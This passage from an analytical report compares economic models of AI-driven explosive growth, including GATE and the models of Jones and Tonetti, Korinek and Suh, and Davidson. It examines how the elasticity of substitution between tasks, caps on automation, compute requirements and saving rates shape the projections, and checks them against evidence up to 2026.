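The elasticity alone doesn't explain the differences in growth. With the same elasticity (σ = 0.3), Jones and Tonetti get both the slowest growth in the table and a result in which income becomes infinite.

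### The elasticities on one scale

Putting every elasticity into the same two formulas shows how much σ could matter. The first gives the output ceiling when machines do half of all tasks, as a multiple of output when people do all of them. The second gives the fraction of the remaining tasks that machines must take over each year to contribute 30 percentage points of growth. Both formulas apply to output as a whole, except in GATE, where they apply to the labour composite, which combines the work of people and AI.

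| Source of the value | σ | Ceiling at 50% automation, with / without reallocation | Automation needed each year, with / without reallocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATE, lowest setting (ρ = −5) | 0.17 | 2.3 / 1.1 | 25% / 150% |
| Jones and Tonetti | 0.3 | 2.7 / 1.3 | 21% / 70% |
| Korinek and Suh | 0.5 | 4 / 2 | 15% / 30% |
| GATE, default (ρ = −0.65) | 0.61 | 5.8 / 2.9 | 12% / 20% |
| GATE, highest setting (ρ = −0.2) | 0.83 | 64 / 32 | 5% / 6% |
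| Davidson and colleagues, 2026 | 1 | No ceiling | Formula does not apply |

The rates in the last column are continuously compounded, which is why one of them exceeds 100%. At a rate of 150%, machines take over 78% of the remaining tasks within a year. Thirty percentage points of continuous growth also compound to 35% over a full year, so reaching the explosive-growth threshold takes about an eighth less automation than the table shows.

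The ceilings apply from any starting point, because each halving of the human share multiplies the ceiling by the same factor. In GATE, the first halving takes the automated share from 10% to 55%. In Jones and Tonetti's data, the next halving would take the automated share from 81% to about 90%.

If displaced workers can't move to other tasks, every ceiling at 50% automation is half as high. Machines also need to take over tasks only slightly faster at GATE's highest elasticity of substitution between tasks, but six times as fast at its lowest. When tasks are strong complements, most of the gain from automation comes from displaced workers moving to the bottleneck tasks.

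If automation continues at the historical pace of 1.7% a year in Jones and Tonetti's data, it contributes 2.4 percentage points of growth with σ at 0.3 and 4.3 points with GATE's default σ. GATE's highest σ gives only about 10 points. For automation at that pace to contribute 30 points, σ would have to be about 0.94. Explosive growth therefore requires much faster automation, unless σ is close to 1 (the Cobb-Douglas case).

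### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row of the next table changes one assumption and keeps the rest of the model the same, except where noted. The results come either from published simulations or from calculations using the models' equations.

| Change | Model | Before | After | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation stops at 60% | Davidson, 2023 | 85% peak growth | 23% peak growth | Published |
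| Half of tasks need up to nine more powers of ten of compute | Davidson, 2023 | 109% peak growth | 37% peak growth | Published |
| Full automation in 5 years instead of 20 | Korinek and Suh | 19% peak, 18% long run | 22% peak, 18% long run | Calculated |
| Machines improve as fast as in the computer sector | Jones and Tonetti | Output per person 3% above trend in 2040 | 140% above trend | Published |
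| σ from 0.61 to 0.17 | GATE | 30% growth sustainable at 70% automation | At 92% automation | Calculated |
| σ from 0.3 to 0.5 | Jones and Tonetti | 3% above trend in 2040 | 4% above trend | Published drafts, each refitted to history |
| σ from 1 to 0.3 | Davidson and colleagues, 2026 | Infinite output within six years | Labour side outside software rises 2% to 8% | Calculated |
| AI helps with research and production | Davidson, 2023 | 12 years from 20% to full automation | About 5 years | Published |
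| AI automates research | Korinek and Suh | 18% long-run growth | Infinite output shortly after year 10 | Published |
| Households save 27% instead of 56% | Korinek and Suh | 18% long-run growth | 3.5% | Calculated |
| A fixed factor earns 10% of income | Korinek and Suh | 18% long-run growth | 11% early on, eventually zero | Calculated |

Davidson's 2021 probability of explosive growth depends mainly on whether AI can replace every worker, and his 2023 growth rates depend on how far and how fast automation goes. GATE's growth rate depends mainly on how much computing power automation requires. Korinek and Suh's 18% growth rate reflects how productive machines are and how much people save after full automation. Jones and Tonetti's result depends most on how fast machines improve. The 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues is the only one whose headline result depends mainly on σ, along with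 high returns to research on AI hardware and software.

### What happens if automation stops partway?

*Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth*, a post summarising an academic paper, tests the full-automation assumption most directly. The paper modifies Davidson's 2023 model to limit the share of tasks that AI can ever do, which could result from regulation or from customers preferring human workers. The post cites DoNotPay, a start-up that planned to have an AI system coach a lawyer during a court hearing until state bar associations threatened it with criminal charges. AI might be able to do such work but not be allowed to, and growth depends on what firms deploy.

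In the modified model, larger training runs automate more tasks as before until the automated share reaches the limit, where it stays for good.

| Highest automated share | How long growth stays at 10% or more | Peak growth of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Never reaches 10% | 6% |
| 40% | 5 years | 12% |
| 60% | 10 years | 23% |
| 80% | 14 years | 44% |
| 90% | 34 years | 60% |
| 95% | 47 years | 71% |
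| 99% | 63 years | 81% |
| 100% | Indefinitely | 85% |

Growth reaches 10% in 2037 or 2038 with a limit of 60% or more, but not until 2044 with a limit of 40%. Peak growth exceeds 30% once the limit passes some point between 60% and 80%. Leaving a tenth of tasks to people lowers the peak by less than a third, but the boom then ends after 34 years instead of continuing indefinitely. According to the post, sceptics are right that growth falls to the rate of the slowest-improving task in the long run.

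The post doesn't give a value for σ, but the length of the booms is a clue. When automation is capped at 95%, growth stays at or above 10% for 47 years, which multiplies output by at least 88. With full reallocation, 95% automation can raise output to at most 72 times its starting level if σ is 0.3, or 400 times if σ is 0.5. The result therefore needs either a σ above 0.3 or substantial growth from other sources, such as technical progress outside AI.

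A second experiment lets machines eventually do every task but makes some tasks much harder to automate. It varies both the share of hard tasks and the extra training compute they require.

| Share of hard tasks | Extra compute (powers of ten) | Peak growth | Years from 10% growth to full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 109% | 5 |
| 10% | 3 | 59% | 6 |
| 10% | 9 | 60% | 15 |
| 30% | 9 | 35% | 24 |
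| 50% | 9 | 37% | 41 |

Peak growth stays above 30% in every published run of this kind, even when full automation comes 41 years after growth reaches 10%. When the hard tasks are few but very hard, growth can peak before full automation. (The two experiments have different baselines, 85% and 109%, probably because the second also changes how automation begins. Comparisons therefore work only within each experiment.)

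One reader of the post objected that physical and cognitive work are likely to be automated at different speeds. Robots spread through car factories slowly, are expensive to copy and can move only at limited speeds. A firm that already uses AI for legal work can switch to a better model with a software update. If that is right, the automated share might jump and then rise slowly, similar to the path in Korinek and Suh's scenario with a bout of automation. An overall limit of 80% would then not show the long period when machines do most office work but little physical work.

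Two features of the experiment also favour large booms. First, Davidson's model moves displaced workers to the remaining tasks immediately. With a limit of 80% and σ at 0.5, output can rise 25-fold if they move, enough for about 12 years of 30% growth, but only fivefold if they don't, enough for about six years. Second, the limit is unanticipated, since nothing else in the model changes until automation reaches it. Investors who expected automation to stop would presumably spend less on AI beforehand, so automation would reach the limit later and growth would peak at a lower rate.

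### Computing requirements in GATE

Potlogea and Ho report that, with GATE's default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks and passes 30% when AI can do roughly 50% to 70%. The upper end of that range matches the earlier estimate that the economy can sustain 30% growth once the automated share reaches about 70%, and it is close to the level at which growth becomes explosive in the capped runs of Davidson's model.

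They also report that much stronger bottlenecks between tasks usually do not prevent a large acceleration in the first five years, but they give no growth rates for those runs. The ceiling formula gives some idea of the effect. For capital to earn enough to sustain 30% growth, the labour composite must reach about 17 times its starting level. The table shows how much automation that takes.

| σ | Automated share needed, with reallocation | Without reallocation |
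|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 92% | Almost 100% |
| 0.61 | 70% | 86% |
| 0.83 | 44% | 49% |

Each tenfold increase in training compute automates another 15 percentage points of tasks. Lowering σ from its default to the bottom of the range therefore means that sustained explosive growth requires about 1.4 more powers of ten of training compute. Epoch AI expects the compute used in training runs to grow by five powers of ten per decade, so the delay is just under three years.

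The compute needed for full automation matters more than σ. Raising it from $10^{36.5}$ to $10^{41}$ effective FLOP, the top of its range, delays the same point by about 3.7 powers of ten, while lowering it to $10^{33}$ brings that point forward by 2.9. Varying the compute requirement across its range therefore moves the point by more than six powers of ten, about twice as much as varying σ does.

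Potlogea and Ho then enabled all three of GATE's optional frictions. They divided research spending by ten, prevented workers from changing tasks, and had investors assume a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks. Growth at 40% automation was 12% a year, similar to the fastest growth in East Asia during the twentieth century, and it still became explosive around full automation.

Because these changes occur together, we can't tell how much each one slows growth. The investors' uncertainty also ends before the 12% measurement. They consider only two possibilities, a limit of 30% and full automation, so they know full automation is coming once machines can do more than 30% of tasks. A test with possible limits at 50%, 70% and 90% would have kept investors uncertain for much longer.

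Lower investment also slows growth in GATE surprisingly little. By default, the planner initially puts 24% of world output into AI, or about $25 trillion in 2025. Adding the research friction and investor uncertainty lowers this share to around 15%. If all the money were spent on chips, this cut of more than a third would reduce the number bought in the first year by only about 12%, because rapid expansion makes the last chips extremely expensive.

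### Machine improvement and research

In Jones and Tonetti's projections, faster machines affect growth much more than the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) does, because they speed up automation from the start and every gain feeds into research.

Bottlenecks still slow the explosion in Jones and Tonetti's computer case. Their rough check, a simple equation with the same strength of feedback, reaches infinite income in 23 years, while the full model takes about 40 years. They attribute the delay to the tasks that still need people.

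Their projection with historical values is also sensitive to the returns to research (φ), though mainly in the distant future. Changing φ from −2 to −0.7, the estimate that allows for declining researcher ability, raises their measure of feedback, Φ, from 0.95 to about 1.7. Growth would then eventually explode even without faster machines, but by the same simple equation this would take more than 70 years, and bottlenecks would probably delay it further.

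GATE can't provide a comparable test because its AI doesn't improve general technology. *GATE* notes that growth often levels off after full automation in models where it comes only from accumulating machines and AI workers, and suggests adding general research to test whether this still happens. Korinek and Suh's results suggest it might not, since their 18% plateau disappears when machines also do research.

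GATE also cannot easily represent software that improves explosively while the rest of the economy changes little. According to Potlogea and Ho, software efficiency in GATE can rise by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grows at an absurd rate, such as 1,000%. In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, by contrast, software research takes off while AI still does only 5% of other work.

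### Saving and fixed factors

Korinek and Suh's 18% growth rate depends on households saving 56% of output. If they saved 27%, about the current world average, growth after full automation would be only 3.5%. They would have to save about 72% for growth to reach the explosive threshold.

Full automation therefore accounts for only a small part of the headline rate. The rest comes from assuming that households would roughly double their saving in response to high returns. The owners of AI companies might save that much more, since they would receive much of the income and already have more than they can spend, but workers whose wages had collapsed probably couldn't.

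Fixed factors matter too, because they lower the return on each additional machine. GATE leaves them out by default but lets users assign them up to 30% of income. With a 30% share, a 17-fold rise in the labour composite with unchanged capital would multiply output by 2.7, compared with 6.3 at the default. An economy with a large fixed factor would therefore need much more automation before it could grow at 30% a year.

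### Why full automation hides the effect of σ

The elasticity σ caps output only while people still do some tasks. It measures how easily the economy can change the proportions between tasks. Once machines can do every task, the economy can expand all of them together, so those proportions no longer have to change.

Stopping automation partway in Korinek and Suh's model shows how abrupt this change is. People in the model stop adding machines when capital earns 14% a year. The next table shows where output would level off, as a multiple of its starting level, calculated from their formula for the capital stock at that point.

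| Automation stops at | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 6 | 12 |
| 99% | 160 | 1,100 |
| 100% | No limit, 18% growth | No limit, 18% growth |

Lowering the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) from 0.5 to 0.3 reduces the final level of output by a factor of seven at 99% automation, but doesn't change long-run growth at 100%. A lower elasticity increases the one-off gain from full automation, because the economy starts out more constrained. With the initial capital stock, automating everything raises output by 54% if σ is 0.3 and by 31% if it is 0.5.

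In GATE, σ still affects the level of output after full automation, because some tasks need far more computing power than others. Once the AI system is trained well enough to do every task, matching one worker's labour, spread evenly across all tasks, takes about $10^{21.7}$ operations a year with the default σ and about $10^{22.5}$ with the lowest. The same chips therefore supply about one-seventh as much labour with the lowest σ. But better software reduces the computing power needed for every task by the same proportion, so the growth rate is the same in both cases.

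This conclusion depends on machines improving at a similar pace across tasks. Even if machines can do every task, σ matters again if they stop improving at an essential one, such as running physical experiments. Benjamin Jones raised this objection to the 2021 report, and none of these headline results accounts for it.

A model that guarantees full automation can therefore look insensitive to σ even if bottlenecks are strong. When Epoch AI announced *GATE*, it said that every task in the model eventually becomes automatable, given enough computing power and innovation. A lower σ delays the acceleration, but full automation eventually removes the bottleneck. Potlogea and Ho conclude from their simulations that economists overrate such bottlenecks, but the simulations they describe all end with machines able to do every task. Those simulations show that bottlenecks don't last if full automation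 arrives, which most sceptics would accept.

In his review for Epoch AI, Golub worried that σ might change over time. Given the guarantee, such changes could delay the boom or make it uneven, but they couldn't stop it as long as the automated share still reached 100%.

A stronger test would stop automation partway and then vary σ. According to Epoch AI's current documentation, the model allows this, because the highest automation limit that investors consider possible also sets the actual limit. Potlogea and Ho report no such run, but the ceiling formula gives a rough estimate of the result. If automation stopped at 80%, the labour composite could rise 46-fold with the default σ and sixfold with the lowest. If workers also couldn't change tasks, the lowest σ would allow a rise of only 35%, enough for little more than one year of explosive growth.

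## How well does the evidence support the assumed elasticities and automation paths?

None of these models takes its elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) from a study that measured substitution between individual tasks. The closest is Humlum's estimate of substitution between three broad groups of occupations, which Korinek and colleagues cite for their value of 0.5. The values in GATE and in Jones and Tonetti's model are based on an older literature about how firms substitute between machines and workers in general. The evidence for the path of the automated share (f) is even weaker. GATE is the easiest model to check, because Epoch AI gives a reason for almost every default.

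### What economists have measured

GATE's default elasticity comes from research on the US economy. In *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020) pooled 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017. Each estimate is the percentage by which firms raise capital per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital. They examined how the estimates varied with the methods used and put the long-run elasticity for the whole economy between 0.45 and 0.87. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same range.

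A larger survey, *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021), collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies and found a lower value. The estimates average 0.9, but much of that reflects publication bias. An imprecise estimate is statistically significant only if it is large, so if researchers prefer to publish significant results, imprecise studies will report larger elasticities on average. The survey found this pattern, and correcting for it lowers the average to 0.5.

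Giving more weight to the better methods lowers the estimated elasticity further, to 0.3, with a 95% confidence interval that extends up to 0.6. Gechert and colleagues acknowledge that "better" is partly a matter of judgement, but getting 0.3 only requires accepting that comparing industries is more reliable than comparing countries, and that a study should use information about firms' demand for capital as well as labour. GATE's default of 0.61 is at the top of this interval, and Jones and Tonetti's 0.3 matches the central estimate.

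In their survey, Knoblach and colleagues attribute most of the variation in estimates to how studies model technological change, whereas Gechert and colleagues find in theirs that this makes little systematic difference. Both groups reject the Cobb-Douglas elasticity of 1.

### Why σ could be lower than these estimates

Firms can respond to higher wages by automating more tasks, so the economy-wide elasticity is an upper bound on σ. The task model from Aghion and colleagues gives a sense of how large the gap could be. It implies

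$$\frac{K}{L} = \frac{f}{1-f}\left(\frac{w}{r}\right)^{\sigma}$$

where K/L is capital per worker, w is the wage and r is the yearly cost of a unit of capital. Capital per worker can rise because wages rise or because machines take over more tasks.

Suppose σ is 0.3 and machines do half of all tasks. Suppose also that wages then double relative to the cost of capital while the automated share rises to 55%. The wage increase alone raises capital per worker by 23%, and automation raises it by a further 22%, so together they raise it by 50%. An economist who attributed the whole increase to wages would report an elasticity of 0.59, almost GATE's default. Studies that allow for a trend in technology can correct for some of this error, but the two surveys disagree about such trends, so it is hard to know how much.

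Researchers also describe the link between σ and the economy-wide elasticity differently. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) treats the automated share as governing the economy-wide elasticity in task models. Jones and Tonetti derive that the economy-wide elasticity can exceed σ only if that share changes.

The estimates are therefore more useful for limiting the range of σ than for setting its value. If the economy-wide elasticity is below 1, σ must be below 1 too, which is evidence against the value Davidson and colleagues use in their main results.

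The estimates are much less informative about what happens once AI can do most work. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* sets aside perfect substitution between AI and labour because it would require an elasticity far above existing estimates. But task models commonly assume perfect substitution within each task, as *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) explains. If machines could do every task, they would also be perfect substitutes for labour in the economy as a whole, even if decades of earlier data showed an elasticity of 0.3.

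### From 0.45–0.87 to GATE's default

Epoch AI converts both ends of the range to the substitution parameter, ρ, which gives about −1.22 and −0.15. It then averages the two to get −0.69.

*GATE* makes a small arithmetic error in giving the result as −0.65. The correct figure corresponds to a σ of 0.59 instead of 0.61. When machines can do 92% of tasks, this correction lowers the output ceiling from about 540 times its starting level to about 440. At 47% automation, the ceiling barely changes.

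The choice of what to average matters more than the error. Averaging the two elasticities directly gives 0.66, which would raise the ceiling at 92% automation to about 1,400. With Gechert and colleagues' elasticity of 0.3, the ceiling would be only 34. At 0.3, GATE could sustain 30% growth only once machines could do about 88% of tasks, compared with 70% at the default elasticity.

Epoch AI chose GATE's range for ρ loosely. The upper end corresponds to a σ of 0.83, so the range excludes the highest values in the range on which the default is based. According to the paper, values of ρ very close to zero or far below it can make the calculations unstable, so the range may partly reflect what the software can solve.

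The surveys raise a bigger problem for how GATE combines the labour composite with ordinary capital. It uses a Cobb-Douglas form, which assumes an elasticity of 1, a value both surveys reject. The choice of elasticity makes little difference early on. If the labour composite rises by 37% and capital stays the same, output rises by 23% in GATE, compared with 19% if the elasticity were 0.3.

The difference is much larger later. With GATE's starting income shares of 65% for labour and 35% for capital, a 17-fold rise in the labour composite multiplies output by 6.3 in GATE, but by only 3.4 if the elasticity between capital and the composite is 0.61, and by 1.6 if it is 0.3. At these lower elasticities, the economy would need far more buildings and equipment to make full use of its AI workers. GATE's results near full automation may therefore be too high even if its σ is right.

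### Where the 10% starting share comes from

Epoch AI assumes that machines can do 10% of tasks at the start of its GATE model, partly because spending on computing rose from nothing to about 0.1% of world output by the 2000s. The share of tasks that machines do can be much larger than their share of spending, because complementary tasks become very cheap once machines do them. Under GATE's assumptions about the computing power each task needs, spending 0.1% of output on computing implies that about 10% of tasks are automated.

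A footnote in the paper instead puts chip revenue at 0.4% of world output in 2005. If computing power stays the same, a spending share four times as large implies a starting automated share of roughly 16% in GATE's equations. That is within Epoch AI's range of 5% to 20%, and it would change the growth path little, because the automated share would still rise to 100% over the same range of training compute.

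The other reason is Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2019 study of automation in the United States. According to *GATE*, they found a net change of about 10% in the task content of production between 1987 and 2017. This is a change over 30 years, whereas GATE needs the level at one date. The figure also includes automation by all kinds of machines and subtracts new tasks that people took on, which *AI and jobs* notes can offset the work lost to machines.

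The same net change, 10% over 30 years, is about a third of a percent a year, far below Jones and Tonetti's estimate of 1.7%. At their rate, machines would have automated 40% of the remaining tasks in that time. Part of the gap is presumably because Jones and Tonetti count only tasks that existed in 1950, so new work for people never lowers their automated share. With σ at 0.3, the slower rate would add 0.5 percentage points to annual growth and the faster rate 2.4.

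Epoch AI's documentation also gives a practical reason for starting above zero. If machines could do nothing at the start, the computing power used to run AI would have no value in the model. The 10% is therefore best read as a reasonable starting point for the simulation, not a measurement of what AI could do in 2025.

### Where the compute requirement comes from

The requirement for full automation, $10^{36.5}$ effective FLOP, has a larger effect on GATE's results and a weaker basis. Epoch AI describes it as a rough central estimate from Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, where TAI stands for transformative AI. She compared the training of AI with the human brain, the genome, a human lifetime and evolution. The approach she gave most weight assumes that a transformative system would be a neural network that runs on about as much computation as a brain:

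$$\text{training compute} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

F is the computation the system uses per second. Cotra's central estimate is 10¹⁶ operations, ten times her central estimate for the brain. P is the number of adjustable parameters, around 3 × 10¹⁴, and the constants K and α determine how much training data a system of that size needs. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to measure whether the system's performance has improved.

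Cotra found any horizon from one second to several years plausible and called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. A year has about 30 million seconds, so this choice alone can change the estimate by a factor of more than $10^7$. As a result, her median estimates for neural networks run from about $10^{31}$ to $10^{38}$ operations. GATE's range is similarly wide, from $10^{33}$ to $10^{41}$.

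The estimate also needs a conversion that *GATE* does not mention. Cotra estimated the computation needed for training with the algorithms of 2020, according to an earlier Epoch AI summary of her work, but GATE measures effective compute relative to the algorithms of 2025. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the same training would need about 140 times less computation by the start of 2025, and GATE's requirement would fall from $10^{36.5}$ to about $10^{34.4}$.

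The threefold rate comes from *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post that looks back at Cotra's forecast. Cotra expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year. The post cites a 2025 review by John Crox, based on Epoch AI's data, which found that they improved by about 200% a year. Together with growth in physical computing, this made effective compute grow 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. When Crox put the new figures into Davidson's 2023 model, the expected date of human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

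Cotra's low estimate rested mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress than this because nobody could yet measure progress towards transformative AI directly. Epoch AI made a similar adjustment in GATE. It cites an estimate that language-model algorithms double in efficiency every eight months, but assumes a doubling every 16 months because progress towards automating all tasks is probably slower than progress on narrow tests. That may be true, but similar caution made Cotra's forecast much too slow.

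The point at which automation begins to rise is even more of a guess, and Epoch AI says it has only "weak evidence" for it. The lower end of the range for the FLOP gap comes from AI researchers who expect rapid gains from modest increases in compute. Epoch AI simply assumes for the upper end that automation begins to rise after another hundredfold increase in compute.

The default assumes that a decade of scaling adds five powers of ten. This is close to the growth of physical computing alone, which gains 5.6 powers of ten in a decade at 3.6-fold a year. Effective compute, which also includes better algorithms, gains five powers of ten in about five years at 10.7-fold a year.

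### Training runs, spending and growth since 2025

These growth rates can be used to check GATE's automation path against the record. GATE starts in January 2025 with a largest training run of 5 × 10²⁵ effective FLOP, which is Epoch AI's estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra. The table extends that figure at 10.7-fold and 6.1-fold a year. The slower rate combines the observed growth of physical computing with GATE's assumption for software. The table also includes the extra computation per use that GATE allows.

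| Effective FLOP for full automation | When automation begins to rise (faster / slower) | Tasks AI could do in December 2026 (faster / slower) |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{33}$, lowest setting | Autumn 2025 / start of 2026 | 37% / 26% |
| $10^{34.4}$, default converted to 2025 algorithms | Spring 2026 / autumn 2026 | 21% / 12% |
| $10^{36.5}$, default | Spring 2027 / start of 2028 | 10% / 10% |
| $10^{41}$, highest setting | Spring 2029 / mid-2030 | 10% / 10% |

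At 30% automation, growth in GATE can exceed 20% a year. World output is growing far more slowly than that, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab saw no decisive evidence of a transformation as of July 2026. The lowest setting is therefore hard to reconcile with this evidence, unless firms are very slow to use what AI can already do. Under the default setting, automation would not yet have begun to rise at the actual pace of training, so we would not expect faster growth yet.

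The growth data also count against Korinek and Suh's five-year and 20-year scenarios. If the five-year scenario had begun in May 2023, when Hinton made the remark its dates are based on, machines would have been doing 84% of tasks by May 2026, and growth would have been near its peak of 22%. The 20-year scenario would have raised growth roughly three percentage points above business as usual from the start, and that increase should also be visible by now. Either scenario could still describe a transition that begins later.

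Actual spending on AI is much lower than in GATE's simulations, where the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of world output. Epoch AI roughly estimates that major AI firms spent about $200 billion in 2024, or 0.2% of world output, and even five times as much would be less than 1%. OpenAI's Stargate project, a $500 billion commitment to AI infrastructure, would come to less than half a percent of world output even if OpenAI spent it all in one year.

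Potlogea and Ho try to explain why GATE predicts far more investment in 2025 than actually occurred. World labour income is about $50 trillion a year, and much of it would go to AI that did all that work, so huge investments could pay off. Companies capture only part of the benefit, but including this in GATE barely changes its predicted investment for 2025. Including investor uncertainty still leaves the prediction far above the actual level. Potlogea and Ho also mention possible regulation and taxes, the unknown cost of robots, and investors' tendency to follow one another.

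The GATE paper concludes that its simulations should count as at least some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but allows that the model might be wrong in ways that investors can see. That possibility deserves at least as much weight, because GATE assumes a planner who has information no investor has: from the first day, the planner knows that AI will eventually do every task.

### Success on tasks and the automated share

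AI's success rate on a set of work tasks can be much higher than the automated share. If an AI company's agents, working alone, completed half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that its researchers gave them, the automated share could still be far below 50%, even for research at that company.

The success rate would cover only tasks of a certain length that researchers chose to hand over, and presumably they would seldom hand over work that an agent had no chance of completing. If tasks of that length made up a quarter of researchers' work and researchers gave half of them to agents, the agents would complete only about 6% of the work in this way.

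A success rate also differs from the share of tasks that AI can do. Agents that complete half of all tasks might do half the types of task reliably, or every type correctly about half the time. Only the first case would count as an automated share of 50% in the growth models, because an unreliable agent still needs a person to check its work.

Research at an AI company is also a tiny part of the economy, and it is unusually well suited to AI. AI's abilities are uneven. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the tasks AI systems could handle were 40 to 100 times shorter than in the standard results when the systems had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Task length is measured by how long the work takes a person. Physical work adds further obstacles.

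Broader tests have the same limitation. OpenAI's GDPval is a set of realistic tasks from many occupations, and by February 2026 the best models had matched industry experts on it. AI's economic effects were still muted, and Epoch AI attributed this gap partly to the test's tasks being clean and well defined. An Epoch AI researcher then tried AI on three tasks from his own job, including rebuilding GATE's interactive website. The AI produced a working site, but the site's growth figures were far below GATE's.

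The other two tasks were writing an article and publishing one online, and AI's work on both was too poor to use. The researcher estimated a 50% chance that AI would succeed at the website task by late 2027, at publishing by mid-2028, and at writing by around the end of 2028.

The researcher also explained why he would not lose his job if AI succeeded at all three tasks. If AI could write good questions for a podcast interview, he would spend more time asking good follow-up questions during the recording. Most of the growth models assume this kind of reallocation of labour, which here happens within a single job. The example also shows why a list of tasks drawn up in advance can overstate automation, since people often discover the next bottleneck only when they reach it.

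### Which observations separate the models

Some of the evidence already counts against particular assumptions, while the rest fits fast and slow models equally well.

| Observation | Hard to reconcile with | Does not distinguish between |
|---|---|---|
| Economy-wide elasticity below 1 | σ = 1, as in Davidson and colleagues' main results | Values of σ below about 0.6 |
| AI spending far below a quarter of world output | GATE's planner, who is certain of full automation | Models that don't predict AI spending |
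| No clear acceleration in output by mid-2026 | Korinek and Suh's five-year scenario if it began in 2023, and GATE's lowest compute requirement | GATE's default compute requirement and Jones and Tonetti's historical projection |
| Effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year | The later dates in Davidson's original 2023 model | Values of σ |
| AI matching industry experts on GDPval | None of the models | All of them |

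The output data are weaker evidence than they might seem. If actual training runs replaced the planner's, GATE's default and Jones and Tonetti's historical projection would predict about the same growth for 2026 but very different growth a few years later.

The timing also depends on GATE's threshold, which is supported by so little evidence that a user could change it to predict a later acceleration whenever growth failed to arrive. Epoch AI lists calibrating GATE with real-world data as further work. Until that is done, a year of ordinary growth can be evidence against a particular setting of the model, but it is little evidence against the idea that automation will eventually speed up growth.
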